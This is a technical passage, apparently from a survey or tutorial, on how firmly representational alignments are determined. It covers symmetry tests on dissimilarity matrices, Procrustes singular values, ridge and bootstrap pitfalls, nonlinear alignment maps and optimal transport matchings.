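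Testing only a suspected symmetry can miss others that fit better. The obvious candidate for a brain is the left-right mirror. When Hartman and colleagues kept 40% of all possible links, tabu search found a map that fit better than the mirror for all 88 people, and it sent almost no region to its counterpart in the other hemisphere. In sparser networks, with 10% or 15% of links kept, the search recovered most of the mirror.

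Researchers who analyse three-dimensional shapes have studied this problem for longer. *Full and Partial Symmetries of Non-rigid Shapes* (Raviv, Bronstein and colleagues, 2010) defines a symmetry as a map from a shape to itself that preserves distances, and shows that whether a shape is symmetric depends on which distance is used. A person with one arm raised is no longer symmetric in straight-line distances, but remains nearly symmetric in distances measured along the surface of the body. There is a similar choice for representations, for example between straight-line distances and angles, and the test should use the same distance as the fit.

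*Affine-invariant geodesic geometry of deformable 3D shapes* (2010) describes finding these symmetries as local minima of the distortion, which means keeping the local optima that an ordinary fit would discard.

Another approach builds a symmetry from pairs of points. Mukhopadhyay, Bhandarkar and Porikli (2013), in *Detection and Characterization of Intrinsic Symmetry*, begin with points whose surroundings have a similar shape. If a symmetry exchanges $x$ with $x'$ and $y$ with $y'$, then

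$$d(x,y) = d(x',y') \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,y') = d(y,x')$$

Each candidate pair receives a vote from every other pair that satisfies these conditions with it. The pairs with enough votes define a symmetry on part of the shape, which the method then extends to the whole shape. The conditions assume that applying the symmetry twice returns every point to where it started, so the voting won't find a rotation by a third of a turn.

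Combining a few relabellings with low $c$ gives more candidates without further search. Raviv and colleagues use this group structure to explore a shape's symmetries. For approximate symmetries, the $c$ of a combination is at most the sum of the two separate values, $c(\sigma \circ \tau) \le c(\sigma) + c(\tau)$. Two relabellings with $c = 0.01$ each combine into one with $c$ no more than 0.02, which may move items much further than either does alone.

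Training a network to do the matching doesn't remove the problem. *Deep Orientation-Aware Functional Maps* (2022) proves that if every shape in the training set has a mirror symmetry, a network trained only on distances within the shapes has at least two equally good solutions.

### Proving that no exact symmetry exists

A search can find a symmetry but can't show that there is none. For exact symmetries, the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the matrix sometimes can. In *Graph matching*, Aflalo, Bronstein and Kimmel (2014) call a network "friendly" if all its eigenvalues are different and no eigenvector has entries that sum to zero. They prove that a friendly network has no symmetry except the identity. Their result allows weighted links, so it also applies to a table of distances.

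To prove this, suppose $P$ is a symmetry, so $PD = DP$, and let $u$ be an eigenvector with $Du = \lambda u$. Then $D(Pu) = P(Du) = \lambda Pu$, so $Pu$ is also an eigenvector for $\lambda$. The eigenvalues are all different, so $Pu$ must be a multiple of $u$, and since a permutation doesn't change a vector's length, $Pu = u$ or $Pu = -u$. A permutation doesn't change the sum of a vector's entries either, so $Pu = -u$ would make that sum zero, which the definition of friendliness rules out. Hence $Pu = u$ for every eigenvector. The eigenvectors span the whole space, so $P$ is the identity.

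The rectangle fails the test, as it should, because three of its four eigenvectors have entries that sum to zero. Its eigenvalues, 3.5, −0.6, −1.4 and −1.5, are all different. The last two are close because a quarter-turn of the rectangle adds little error. In a square, where a quarter-turn adds no error, they are equal.

*Fast and Accurate Intrinsic Symmetry Detection* (2018) uses the same plus-or-minus property to find symmetries of shapes. If all the eigenvalues differ, every symmetry either keeps each eigenvector or flips its sign, so applying the symmetry twice gives the identity. A rotation by a third of a turn can therefore be a symmetry only if some eigenvalues repeat.

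A network can fail the friendliness test and still have no symmetry. Aflalo and colleagues give the 12-node Frucht graph as an example. Fiori and Sapiro (2014), in *On spectral properties for graph matching and graph isomorphism problems*, relax the condition. They still require all eigenvalues to be different, but they allow the entries of some eigenvectors to sum to zero if enough of those entries are non-zero. When these eigenvectors are sorted from fewest non-zero entries to most, the first must have at least 3, the second at least 5, and so on.

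The proof can also give a margin. Let $\delta$ be the smallest gap between two eigenvalues, and $\beta$ the smallest cosine, ignoring signs, between an eigenvector and the vector of all ones. A relabelling that barely changes the matrix can barely mix the eigenvectors, and it can flip one only if that eigenvector's entries nearly sum to zero. Working through the inequalities gives

$$\lVert D - P D P^\top \rVert_F \ge 2\beta\delta$$

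for every relabelling except the identity. For three points on a line at 0, 1 and 3, the guaranteed minimum is 0.37, while the cheapest relabelling actually changes the matrix by 2. The guarantee is loose, and it has a worse limitation. It concerns the cheapest relabelling, which in a large set is usually a trivial one.

### The catastrophic cost

Xu and Kanan found this problem in two published sets of colours. In CIELAB, a standard colour space designed to match perceived differences, the smallest change that any relabelling produces is 0.0794 for the nine-colour set and 0.0025 for the 93-colour set. The larger set therefore looks about thirty times closer to a tie, yet it is the one that had supported a successful alignment. The 93 colours include near-duplicates, and swapping two of them changes almost nothing. The minimum therefore tends to fall as a set gets denser, whether or not a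 serious confusion is possible.

The catastrophic cost avoids this by counting only relabellings that move at least half the items by more than a quarter of the diameter. This excludes swaps of two near-duplicates but still includes rotations of a colour circle. The thresholds are a matter of judgement. Xu and Kanan tried 15 combinations, varying the required movement from 15% to 40% of the diameter and the required share of items from 30% to 70%. An ideal ring of nine hues scored zero in every combination, and the 93 colours never scored below 0.31.

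| Set of items | Catastrophic cost |
|---|---|
| Nine evenly spaced hues | 0 |
| Twelve evenly spaced orientations, directions of motion or musical tones | 0 |
| A 5 × 5 grid of two properties | 0 |
| 200 objects from THINGS, a collection of everyday objects | 0.224 |
| 93 colours | 0.33 |

The zeros in the table depend on the assumed distances. Nine hues form a perfect ring if hue is an angle and nothing else varies. The same nine colours score 0.159 in CIELAB alone, and 0.085 when the distances come from people's similarity judgements. Xu and Kanan advise calculating the score under every plausible geometry and taking the lowest, since nobody knows in advance which geometry a system will have.

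For any given matrix, a value of zero proves that several translations fit equally well, because the theorem about ties applies once a relabelling is found that moves much of the set without changing any distance. A nonzero value is only an upper bound on the true minimum. It is the lowest value found among the relabellings tried, which for a large set are a tiny fraction of those possible. The 0.224 for the THINGS objects is such a bound, so it does not rule out a relabelling that moves many objects while barely changing the distances.

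### Values in learned representations

A trained network may not preserve a symmetry in its stimuli. Xu and Kanan computed the catastrophic cost in 93 representations from layers of 12 vision models. For the nine hues, the median was 0.123 and the minimum 0.029, so none of the networks preserved the ring exactly. Gratings (striped patterns) at twelve evenly spaced orientations came much closer to a tie, with a minimum within 0.0001 of zero and half the representations below 0.05.

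A cost of 0.123 doesn't show that an alignment is safe. When Xu and Kanan split each network's units in half and aligned the halves, the nine hues produced a catastrophic mismatch in 75% of the representations. The gratings produced one in 52%, even though many of their costs were lower. The cost therefore can't be converted into a failure rate, and Xu and Kanan don't claim that it can. Nor does the comparison show that lower costs are better, because the two sets differ in size and in many other ways. A low cost is still a reason to check more carefully, but a high cost is only weak evidence that the alignment will succeed.

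They also haven't tested the method on natural images or language, where most people would want to use it, but they do describe how the problem could arise there. If two features respond identically to every input in the test set, no comparison based on those inputs can distinguish them. For example, if every dog in a collection of photographs is standing on grass, a feature that detects dogs and one that detects grass might have the same responses. How often this happens in ordinary test sets is an open question.

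### When the matrix itself is unstable

All of these tests treat the dissimilarity matrix as a fixed property of the model. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth give a reason to doubt that it is fixed when the inputs are symmetric. Their simplest example has four neurons that respond to directions on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response falls off as the cosine of the angle from its preferred direction, with negative values set to zero. The task doesn't determine the first neuron's preferred direction, because if all four preferred directions rotate by an angle $\varphi$, a later layer can adjust its weights and still recover the input perfectly.

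The similarities do change. For four test directions, also 90 degrees apart, the similarity between neighbours is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. Opposite directions always have similarity 0. The distances that follow from this are

$$d_{\text{neighbours}} = \sqrt{2 - \sin 2\varphi}, \qquad d_{\text{opposite}} = \sqrt{2}$$

At $\varphi = 0$ the four inputs are all equally far apart, so all 24 relabellings give zero error. At $\varphi = 45^\circ$ they form a square, so only 8 relabellings give zero error, and swapping two neighbours gives an error of 0.29. A symmetry test would therefore give quite different results for two networks that do the same job equally well.

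Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that the similarity matrix stays fixed only when transforming the inputs rotates or reflects the activations. Some networks have this property by design, but ordinary networks don't necessarily have it. In the paper's small trained networks, the matrix kept drifting as training continued, without settling on one solution.

They then trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input, on 180 rotated copies of a single handwritten Japanese character. The larger the offset between two networks' preferred directions, the less alike their similarity matrices were (a correlation of −0.91). The offset was almost unrelated to how well a network reconstructed the images (a correlation of 0.03).

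Larger layers reduce the effect. For broadly tuned neurons like those in the example, the similarity between two inputs varies by at most $\frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$ when $n$ is a multiple of four. This bound is 0.5 for 4 neurons and about 0.025 for 16. Counting neurons can be misleading, though, because training sometimes made 15 neurons line up in four directions, and the matrix then varied as if there were only four neurons.

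The evidence from large models is weaker. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that rotating the input images also changes the similarity matrices of three standard pretrained vision models. They present this only as proof that the effect can occur, because object recognition may depend on an image's orientation, and the rotated versions may not be functionally equivalent.

When several training runs or checkpoints are available, the symmetry test is worth repeating on each, because some symmetries may not appear in all of them. In the four-neuron example, the 8 relabellings that come from the circle add zero error at every offset, while the other 16 do so only at particular offsets.

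## Paired data: reading how firmly a linear or orthogonal fit is fixed

Paired data remove the ties that come from relabelling, but they can still leave the fitted map poorly determined. The map must send every direction of one representation somewhere in the other, and the paired items may barely vary in some of those directions. In a Procrustes fit, the solver already computes singular values that show how firmly the pairs determine the map in each direction.

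Researchers still rely on such fits. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) run several vision models on the same images, so they know which vectors correspond. They use Procrustes fits to map each model into a shared 768-dimensional space, and do the same for several text models. Computing all these maps takes 2.5 seconds. The Procrustes formula returns a map just as quickly when many other maps would fit equally well.

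### The Procrustes solution step by step

*Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* (Arias-Castro, Javanmard and Pelletier, 2018) gives the standard algorithm for the orthogonal fit. The algorithm first computes the $d \times d$ matrix $M = X^\top Y$, where each row of $X$ is paired with the same row of $Y$. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ have mean zero, $M$ is the cross-covariance of the two representations multiplied by the number of pairs. The algorithm then takes the singular value decomposition $M = USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal with entries $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_d \ge 0$. The fitted matrix is $Q^* = UV^\top$.

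To see why this works, expand the squared residual:

$$\lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F^2 = \lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2\operatorname{tr}(Q^\top M)$$

Only the last term depends on $Q$. Substituting the decomposition and writing $Z = V^\top Q^\top U$ gives

$$\operatorname{tr}(Q^\top M) = \sum_i s_i Z_{ii}$$

$Z$ is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every $Z_{ii}$ is 1, which makes $Z$ the identity and $Q$ equal to $UV^\top$.

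If some $s_i$ is zero, $Z_{ii}$ can change without affecting the sum. The solution is therefore unique exactly when $M$ has full rank, that is, when all $d$ singular values are positive. *LDLE* (2021) gives the same condition for fits that also allow a shift, with $M$ computed after subtracting each representation's mean. One zero singular value leaves two solutions, which differ by a flip of one axis. Two or more zeros leave a continuous family, because any rotation among the corresponding axes fits equally well.

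Some applications allow only rotations. Myronenko and Song (2009), in *On the closed-form solution of the rotation matrix*, prove that the best rotation is unique unless $M$ has rank below $d-1$, or $\det M$ is negative and the smallest singular value is repeated. A single zero singular value no longer causes a tie, because only one of the two best orthogonal matrices is a rotation.

When the determinant is negative, the best orthogonal matrix is a reflection, so a solver restricted to rotations has to flip the axis with the smallest singular value. If two axes tie for smallest, it can flip either of them, or any direction in the plane they span, and fit equally well. *An Analysis of SVD for Deep Rotation Estimation* (Levinson, Esteves and colleagues, 2020) gives the example $M = \operatorname{diag}(1,-1)$, which is equally far from every rotation of the plane even though neither singular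 value is small.

Excluding reflections makes sense for a solid object, which can't turn into its mirror image. The coordinates of a learned representation usually have no handedness. Excluding reflections for these representations can hide a real tie between two solutions, or create a tie where the unrestricted fit was unique.

### The cost of leaving the best fit

The same expansion gives the price of every alternative. If $Z$ is not the identity, the squared residual rises by

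$$2\sum_i s_i\,(1 - Z_{ii})$$

Axis $i$ is the direction in column $i$ of $U$ paired with the direction in column $i$ of $V$. Each of these directions usually mixes many neurons. Rotating by an angle $t$ in the plane of axes $i$ and $j$ changes two diagonal entries of $Z$ from 1 to $\cos t$, which raises the squared error by $2(1-\cos t)(s_i + s_j)$. Flipping axis $i$ changes one entry from 1 to −1, which raises the error by $4s_i$.

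Take a fit in three dimensions with singular values 10, 4 and 0.05:

| Change to the best fit | Rise in squared residual |
|---|---|
| Flip axis 1 | 40 |
| Flip axis 2 | 16 |
| Flip axis 3 | 0.2 |
| Quarter-turn of axes 1 and 2 | 28 |
| Quarter-turn of axes 1 and 3 | 20.1 |
| Quarter-turn of axes 2 and 3 | 8.1 |
| 10° turn of axes 2 and 3 | 0.12 |

With a tolerance of 0.3, the near-optimal set has two separate parts. One contains the best fit and turns of up to about 16° away from it. The other contains the fit with axis 3 flipped and small turns away from that. No continuous path of orthogonal matrices connects the two, because a rotation can't change gradually into a reflection. The pairs determine the line of the third axis quite well, since turning it toward either of the other axes makes the fit much worse, but they barely determine which way it points along that line. If a goal depends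 on that axis, the flip may reverse the goal.

The smallest singular value also limits the whole near-optimal set. The squared distance between $Q$ and $Q^*$ is $2\sum_i (1 - Z_{ii})$, so the rise in squared residual is at least $s_d \lVert Q - Q^* \rVert_F^2$. Every map within a tolerance $\epsilon$ therefore satisfies

$$\lVert Q - Q^* \rVert_F \le \sqrt{\epsilon / s_d}$$

In the example, a tolerance of 0.2 allows a distance of 2, which is exactly how far flipping the third axis moves the matrix.

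A singular value has no meaning without a scale. Doubling the number of pairs roughly doubles every $s_i$, and so does doubling the length of all the vectors in $X$. The useful comparison is with noise. Each singular value is a sum over the pairs,

$$s_i = \sum_k (x_k \cdot u_i)(y_k \cdot v_i)$$

where $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the two vectors of pair $k$. A pair adds to the sum if its two members lie on the same side along axis $i$, and subtracts from it if they lie on opposite sides. The axis points the way it does because the first group outweighs the second.

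One way to check this is to compute $U$ and $V$ from half the pairs and the sums from the other half. The held-out sums can be negative, unlike sums from the half used for fitting, where the decomposition sets the signs of the axes to make every sum nonnegative. Suppose there are 1,000 held-out pairs, and the products for an axis have a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard error of their sum is then $0.01 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.32$. A held-out sum of 4 is more than 12 standard errors above zero, but a sum of 0.05 gives no real evidence about the axis's direction.

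### How far noise can move the fitted matrix

A perturbation bound says how much the fit can change when $M$ changes. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Sharp Frobenius-Norm Perturbation Bounds for Subunitary and Positive Polar Factors*, quote the following one from Li and Sun. If $M$ and $\tilde M$ both have full rank, with smallest singular values $s_d$ and $\tilde s_d$, their fitted matrices satisfy

$$\lVert Q^* - \tilde Q^* \rVert_F \le \frac{2}{s_d + \tilde s_d}\,\lVert M - \tilde M \rVert_F$$

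In the three-dimensional example, changing the last entry of $M$ from 0.05 to −0.05 is a change of size 0.1. The bound allows the fit to move by $\frac{2}{0.1} \times 0.1 = 2$, and it does move by 2, because the third axis flips. If the smallest singular value were 4 before and after, a change of the same size could move the fit by at most 0.025.

Xu and Zhang sharpen the bound by using all the singular values, but this makes no difference in the example. They also show that the bound doesn't hold in the spectral norm, which measures the largest error in any one direction. If $M$ and $\tilde M$ have different ranks $r$ and $s$, the factor built only from the non-zero singular values changes by at least $\sqrt{|r-s|}$, however small the change in $M$. Bounds exist for that case too, but they can never guarantee that the factor changes only slightly.

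The bound covers the worst case. For ordinary noise, Levinson and colleagues show that the sensitivity of the fit in the plane of axes $i$ and $j$ is proportional to $1/(s_i + s_j)$, so noise turns the fit most in the planes where turning it adds the least error. If only rotations are allowed and $\det M$ is negative, the smallest singular value enters with a minus sign. The denominator for planes involving that value is then a difference, which can be close to zero even when both singular values are large.

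Suppose every entry of $M$ in the example has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The axes typically turn by about 1° or less, but about 16% of the time the error pushes the third singular value past zero, which reverses the corresponding axis. A researcher who refits the map a few times might see almost no movement and miss the flip.

### Why a low residual does not mean a unique fit

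The smallest squared residual is $\lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2\sum_i s_i$, which depends on the sum of the singular values $s_i$, while whether the fit is unique depends on the smallest one.

Suppose the items in $X$ all lie in a plane in three dimensions, and $Y$ is an exact copy of $X$. The singular values might be 10, 4 and 0. The identity map and a reflection across the plane both fit with zero residual. Now suppose the items in $X$ fill all three dimensions, and $Y$ is a copy with large errors that are uncorrelated with $X$. The singular values might be 10, 4 and 3, with a squared residual of 40. This fit has a much larger residual, but it is unique, and the flip that increases the squared residual least adds 12 to it.

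Theorems about the residual have the same limitation. Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that if two representations have similar tables of inner products, and the points in one are not too close to flat, then some orthogonal map between them has a small residual. That is good evidence that a translation exists, but the theorem bounds only the residual, not the error in the fitted matrix, so the singular values still need checking.

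### Equal singular values

Repeated nonzero singular values don't create a tie in an ordinary Procrustes fit, even though they look like a symmetry. If $M$ is 4 times the identity in two dimensions, both singular values are 4, and $U$ can be any orthogonal matrix as long as $V$ is the same one, so $UV^\top$ is always the identity. Myronenko and Song prove this in general by writing the fit as $M V S^{-1} V^\top$, which doesn't depend on which singular vectors the solver returns.

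However, some methods report the individual directions, which are arbitrary. Canonical correlation analysis finds a direction in each representation such that the paired items' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible, then finds the next best pair of directions, and so on. These directions come from the singular vectors of a cross-covariance matrix computed after rescaling each representation to vary equally in all directions. If the first two correlations are equal, any direction in a plane can be the first one, as long as the matching direction in the other representation rotates with it.

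Someone who inspects the first direction and concludes that it encodes politeness, for example, may be interpreting an arbitrary choice, because a second run on slightly different data could return a blend of politeness and sentence length. Only the plane as a whole is meaningful. Near-ties have a similar effect, because a small change in $M$ can rotate two singular vectors a long way if their singular values are close. The gap between two singular values indicates how stable the individual directions are, while their sum indicates how stable the fitted map is.

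### Too few pairs, and penalties that hide it

With $N$ pairs and the means removed, $M$ has rank at most $N-1$. If 500 pairs link two 768-dimensional representations, at least 269 singular values are zero. Any orthogonal matrix can act on the remaining 269 dimensions without changing the residual, which leaves 36,046 angles free. Standard software still returns a complete orthogonal matrix, without indicating that part of it is arbitrary. The section on what to do after a warning discusses how many pairs are enough.

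An unrestricted linear fit, which has even more freedom, minimises $\lVert XB - Y \rVert_F^2$ over all matrices $B$. The minimiser is unique exactly when the columns of $X$ are linearly independent. If they are not, adding to $B$ any matrix $\Delta$ with $X\Delta = 0$ leaves every prediction for the paired items unchanged. In general, moving from a best-fitting $B$ to $B + \Delta$ raises the squared residual by $\lVert X\Delta \rVert_F^2$. The singular values of $X$ therefore show which directions are loose, regardless of $Y$.

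With 500 linearly independent vectors in 768 dimensions, a linear map can fit any targets with zero residual, even if the pairs are shuffled.

Ridge regression, a common remedy, adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert B \rVert_F^2$ to the objective, which gives exactly one solution for any positive $\lambda$. The penalty selects this solution from among the maps that fit, but the data are no more informative than before.

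In the earlier collection of photographs, every dog stands on grass. Suppose one model has a dog feature and a grass feature that are always equal on these photographs, while the other model has only a dog feature. Any two weights on the first model's features that sum to 1 translate it perfectly into the second on these photographs. A small ridge penalty selects ½ and ½, because those weights have the smallest sum of squares. Photographs of a dog on a sofa and of an empty lawn then both translate to a dog feature at half strength.

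The penalty's influence varies by direction. Let $\sigma^2$ be a squared singular value of $X$. Along that direction, the ridge solution is the ordinary solution multiplied by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a direction with $\sigma^2 = 4$ keeps 80% of its fitted value, and one with $\sigma^2 = 0.05$ keeps about 5%. Replacing the penalty with $\lambda \lVert B - B_0 \rVert_F^2$ and refitting with several random choices of $B_0$ shows which parts of a translation come from the penalty rather than the pairs, because those parts change with $B_0$.

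### Refitting on resampled pairs

The bootstrap in the section on tolerances compared two finished correspondences. This one measures how much the fit itself varies, so each repetition fits a new map to the resampled pairs. The best way to compare the maps is to translate the same set of new inputs with each, since the matrices can differ a lot in directions that don't affect those translations.

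Bootstrap results can be misleading because a resample contains only about 63% of the original pairs, with repeats making up the rest. If there are 1,000 pairs in 768 dimensions, a typical resample has about 632 distinct ones, so every refit is rank-deficient even if the full data determine the map. Giving each pair a random positive weight instead avoids this, because no pair drops out.

A bootstrap can also suggest false stability, because a ridge penalty resolves the same tie in the same way each time. In the dog example, every resample gives weights close to ½ and ½, so the bootstrap gives a very precise estimate of an arbitrary choice. Singular values show the loose direction immediately, so it makes sense to check them before running a bootstrap.

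### What a more flexible map does

Orthogonal maps can rotate and reflect a representation, and linear maps can also stretch it. When neither fits well, using a neural network as the translator usually improves the fit, but it also enlarges the set of maps that fit.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies translations from a neural network to an algorithm, which researchers use to argue that the network "implements" the algorithm. An alignment map $\phi$ reversibly transforms a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. To test the map, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies those coordinates from one run into the other, transforms the result back into activations and lets the network finish. The score is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output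 when the variable is copied between the algorithm's runs in the same way.

Their theorem says that a map with a perfect match exists for any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text or digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
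- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The proof builds $\phi$ to work like a lookup table. Only countably many activation patterns occur, and a real number can take uncountably many values, so each new coordinate can encode the entire pattern. Any variable of the algorithm can then be read from any coordinate. Swapping coordinates between runs creates combinations that the network never produces by itself, and the map can send each of these back to an unused activation pattern that leads to the output the algorithm requires. Such a map fits perfectly but gives no information about how the network works.

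A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They used language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence names two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to predict the recipient's name. The algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear.

Non-linear maps scored perfectly on randomly initialized models of every size. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last assumption. The largest model began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every stage. Orthogonal maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their score roughly followed the model's own performance. The linear result therefore seems more informative, although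 Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even those may partly learn the task.

There were exceptions. The two smallest models aligned less well after training than before it, possibly because their activations had collapsed towards a few directions. A four-layer map dipped at step 1,000, when the model may have been relying on word frequencies and ignoring context.

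In a separate task, a small network compared two pairs of vectors. Even the non-linear map stayed near 50% on one proposed algorithm, which stored a copy of the first vector. The map also failed on its 1.28 million training examples, but scored over 99% on a training set of only 1,000. This suggests it lacked the capacity to memorise the larger set, and a bigger map might have succeeded.

The same danger applies to translations between two networks. As long as all the items differ, a flexible enough map can send each one to any partner, so it can fit shuffled pairs as well as true ones. One control is to train the same kind of map on shuffled pairs, or on an untrained network, and test it on held-out data. If it does about as well as the real translation, we can learn little about the two models from the real translation's good fit.

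Test results also depend on which data is held out. The maps for Pythia worked on new sentences, but a map failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that weren't in its training data. A fair test of a flexible translator should hold out whole groups of items, such as every sentence containing a particular name, and not just a random sample.

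## Transport plans: measuring the price of the next-best matching

A Procrustes fit needs known pairs. When the pairs are unknown, optimal transport chooses them using a table of the cost of each possible match. The solver returns the plan with the lowest total cost, but not the cost of the second-best plan. That second cost is quick to compute when the table is fixed. In Gromov-Wasserstein alignment, the cost of one match depends on all the others, and the same calculation can miss an exact tie between two plans.

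### The linear programme and its prices

Take two items on each side, with these costs:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 3.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Matching straight across gives a total of 1 + 3.1 = 4.1, and matching crosswise gives 2 + 2 = 4. The crosswise matching is better because its total is lower by 0.1, even though it doesn't use the smallest entry in the table.

If every item has weight ½, a plan puts some weight $a$ in each straight cell and $\tfrac12 - a$ in each crosswise cell. Its cost is $2 + 0.1a$, for $a$ between 0 and ½. Because the cost is linear in $a$, its minimum is at one end of that range unless the line is flat. If the last cost were 3 instead of 3.1, the line would be flat and every plan would be optimal. In larger problems with equal weights, the corners of the set of plans are the one-to-one matchings, and if two corners tie for the lowest cost, every mixture of them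 has that cost too.

Every such programme has a dual, which Rioux, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Gromov–Wasserstein Duality*, state for finite sets. It assigns a price $f_i$ to each item on one side and $g_j$ to each item on the other, and makes the weighted total of the prices as large as possible while keeping $f_i + g_j \le C_{ij}$. The best total equals the cost of the cheapest plan. The reduced cost of a cell is what remains after subtracting the prices:

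$$r_{ij} = C_{ij} - f_i - g_j$$

The reduced cost of a cell is zero if the optimal plan puts weight there. If the cell is unused, moving weight there raises the total transport cost by at least the reduced cost per unit of weight.

The actual rise can be larger. In the example, the prices $f = (0, 1)$ and $g = (1, 2)$ are optimal and give the two unused cells reduced costs of 0 and 0.1. The prices $f = (0, 1.1)$ and $g = (0.9, 2)$ are also optimal and give 0.1 and 0. Either way, an unused cell has a reduced cost of zero, even though the best matching is unique. This happens because a matching of $N$ items uses only $N$ cells, while fixing the prices takes $2N-1$. Linear programmers call this degeneracy. (Even then, as Rioux and colleagues note, one can always add a constant to every $f_i$ and subtract it from every $g_j$.)

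The sum of the reduced costs around a closed chain of reassignments is the same for every optimal dual solution. For example, if two items swap partners, one dual solution may give reduced costs of 0 and 0.1 and another may give 0.1 and 0, but the total cost rises by 0.1 either way. Another matching ties with the best one exactly when the reduced costs around some closed chain of reassignments are all zero.

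### Three ways to price the alternatives

The simplest procedure is to forbid one match, by giving its cell in the cost matrix a huge value, and solve again. The increase in total cost is how much worse the fit becomes without that match. An exact solve takes time proportional to $N^3$ (Houry, Feydy and Vialard, 2026, *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms*), so forbidding each of the $N$ matches in turn takes time proportional to $N^4$.

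Closed loops give the same answers faster. An arrow runs from each item $i$ to every other item $k$, and its length is the reduced cost of giving $i$ the partner of $k$. Any alternative matching is a set of closed loops, and their total length is its extra cost over the best matching. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the shortest route between every two items in time $N^3$. These routes give the extra cost of forcing any match or losing any existing one.

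The second procedure lists the $k$ best matchings in order, using Katta Murty's 1968 algorithm. After finding the best matching, it divides all the others into $N-1$ groups. The first group forbids the best matching's first pair, the second keeps that pair but forbids the second pair, and so on. The best matching across all the groups is the second best overall. The algorithm then divides that matching's group in the same way and continues. Solving each problem from scratch takes $O(kN^4)$ time in total, but reusing the dual variables from earlier solves reduces this to $O(kN^3)$.

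The third procedure searches for the near-optimal plan that differs most from the first. If the first plan is a one-to-one matching, the displacement of any other plan from it is linear in the other plan's entries. Maximising this displacement while keeping the total cost within a tolerance of the optimum is therefore another linear programme, with one extra constraint. One way to solve it is to subtract a multiple of each match's displacement from its cost, solve an ordinary transport problem, and adjust the multiple until the plan uses up the tolerance. This usually takes a few dozen solves, each taking $N^3$ time.

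These procedures can lead to quite different conclusions about the same cost table. Suppose each of four items has a cost of 1 when matched with its own partner. The partners of items 1 and 2 are near-duplicates, 1% of the set's diameter apart, and swapping them raises the cost to 1.05 per item. The partners of items 3 and 4 are at opposite ends of the set, and swapping them raises the cost to 1.15 per item. Every other match has a cost of 3.

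| Matching | Total cost | Price | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item to its own partner | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 swapped | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 3 and 4 swapped | 4.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Both pairs swapped | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.505 |
| Any other | 8.0 or more | 4.0 or more | varies |

Murty's algorithm lists the trivial swap first. This is harmless here, but with 20 near-duplicate pairs whose swaps each added only 0.01 to the transport cost, it would list more than a million trivial matchings before the one that exchanges items 3 and 4.

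Forbidding matches one at a time immediately shows an increase of 0.3 in the transport objective for items 3 and 4. This test can still miss a serious rival for an item that also has a near-duplicate, because swapping the item's match for the near-duplicate then raises the objective least. To avoid this, one can force each item to match, in turn, each partner more than a quarter of the diameter away from its present one, and record the smallest increase. That distance is Xu and Kanan's threshold for a renaming.

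With a tolerance of 0.2, the third procedure returns a displacement of 0.33 for a mixture that moves two thirds of the weight of items 3 and 4 to each other's partners. No one-to-one matching within that tolerance has a displacement above 0.005, so the result is an upper bound on the displacement of one-to-one matchings. A small result shows that the cost table has no substantially different alternative within the tolerance, which neither of the other procedures can show with as little computation. If the result is large, the alternative may be only a mixture. Requiring a one-to-one matching makes the problem NP-hard in general, because choosing which swaps to make within the tolerance is a knapsack problem.

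### What smoothing does to a plan

Exact solvers struggle beyond a few thousand items, so most large applications add a smoothing term to the objective:

$$\min_P \; \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} P_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{a_i b_j}$$

The added term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the plan and an even spread, which divides each item's weight among all the targets in proportion to their weights. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this version of the problem by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a table until both have the right sums.

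The smoothed plan is always unique. The transport cost is linear and the divergence is strictly convex, so if two different plans had the same objective value, their average would have a lower value and neither plan would be optimal. As with a ridge penalty, the uniqueness comes from the added term, so the plan would be unique even if all the costs were equal.

For the two-by-two example, let $\Delta = 0.1$ be the gap between the two matchings. The weight $a$ in each cell of the worse matching satisfies

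$$\frac{a}{\tfrac12 - a} = e^{-\Delta / 2\varepsilon}$$

Smoothing of 0.1 puts about 0.19 in each of those cells, which is not far from an even split. Smoothing of 0.01 puts about 0.003 there. Only the ratio of the gap to the smoothing matters:

| Gap between the matchings | Smoothing 1 | Smoothing 0.1 | Smoothing 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact tie) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.244 | 0.189 | 0.003 |
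| 1 | 0.189 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |

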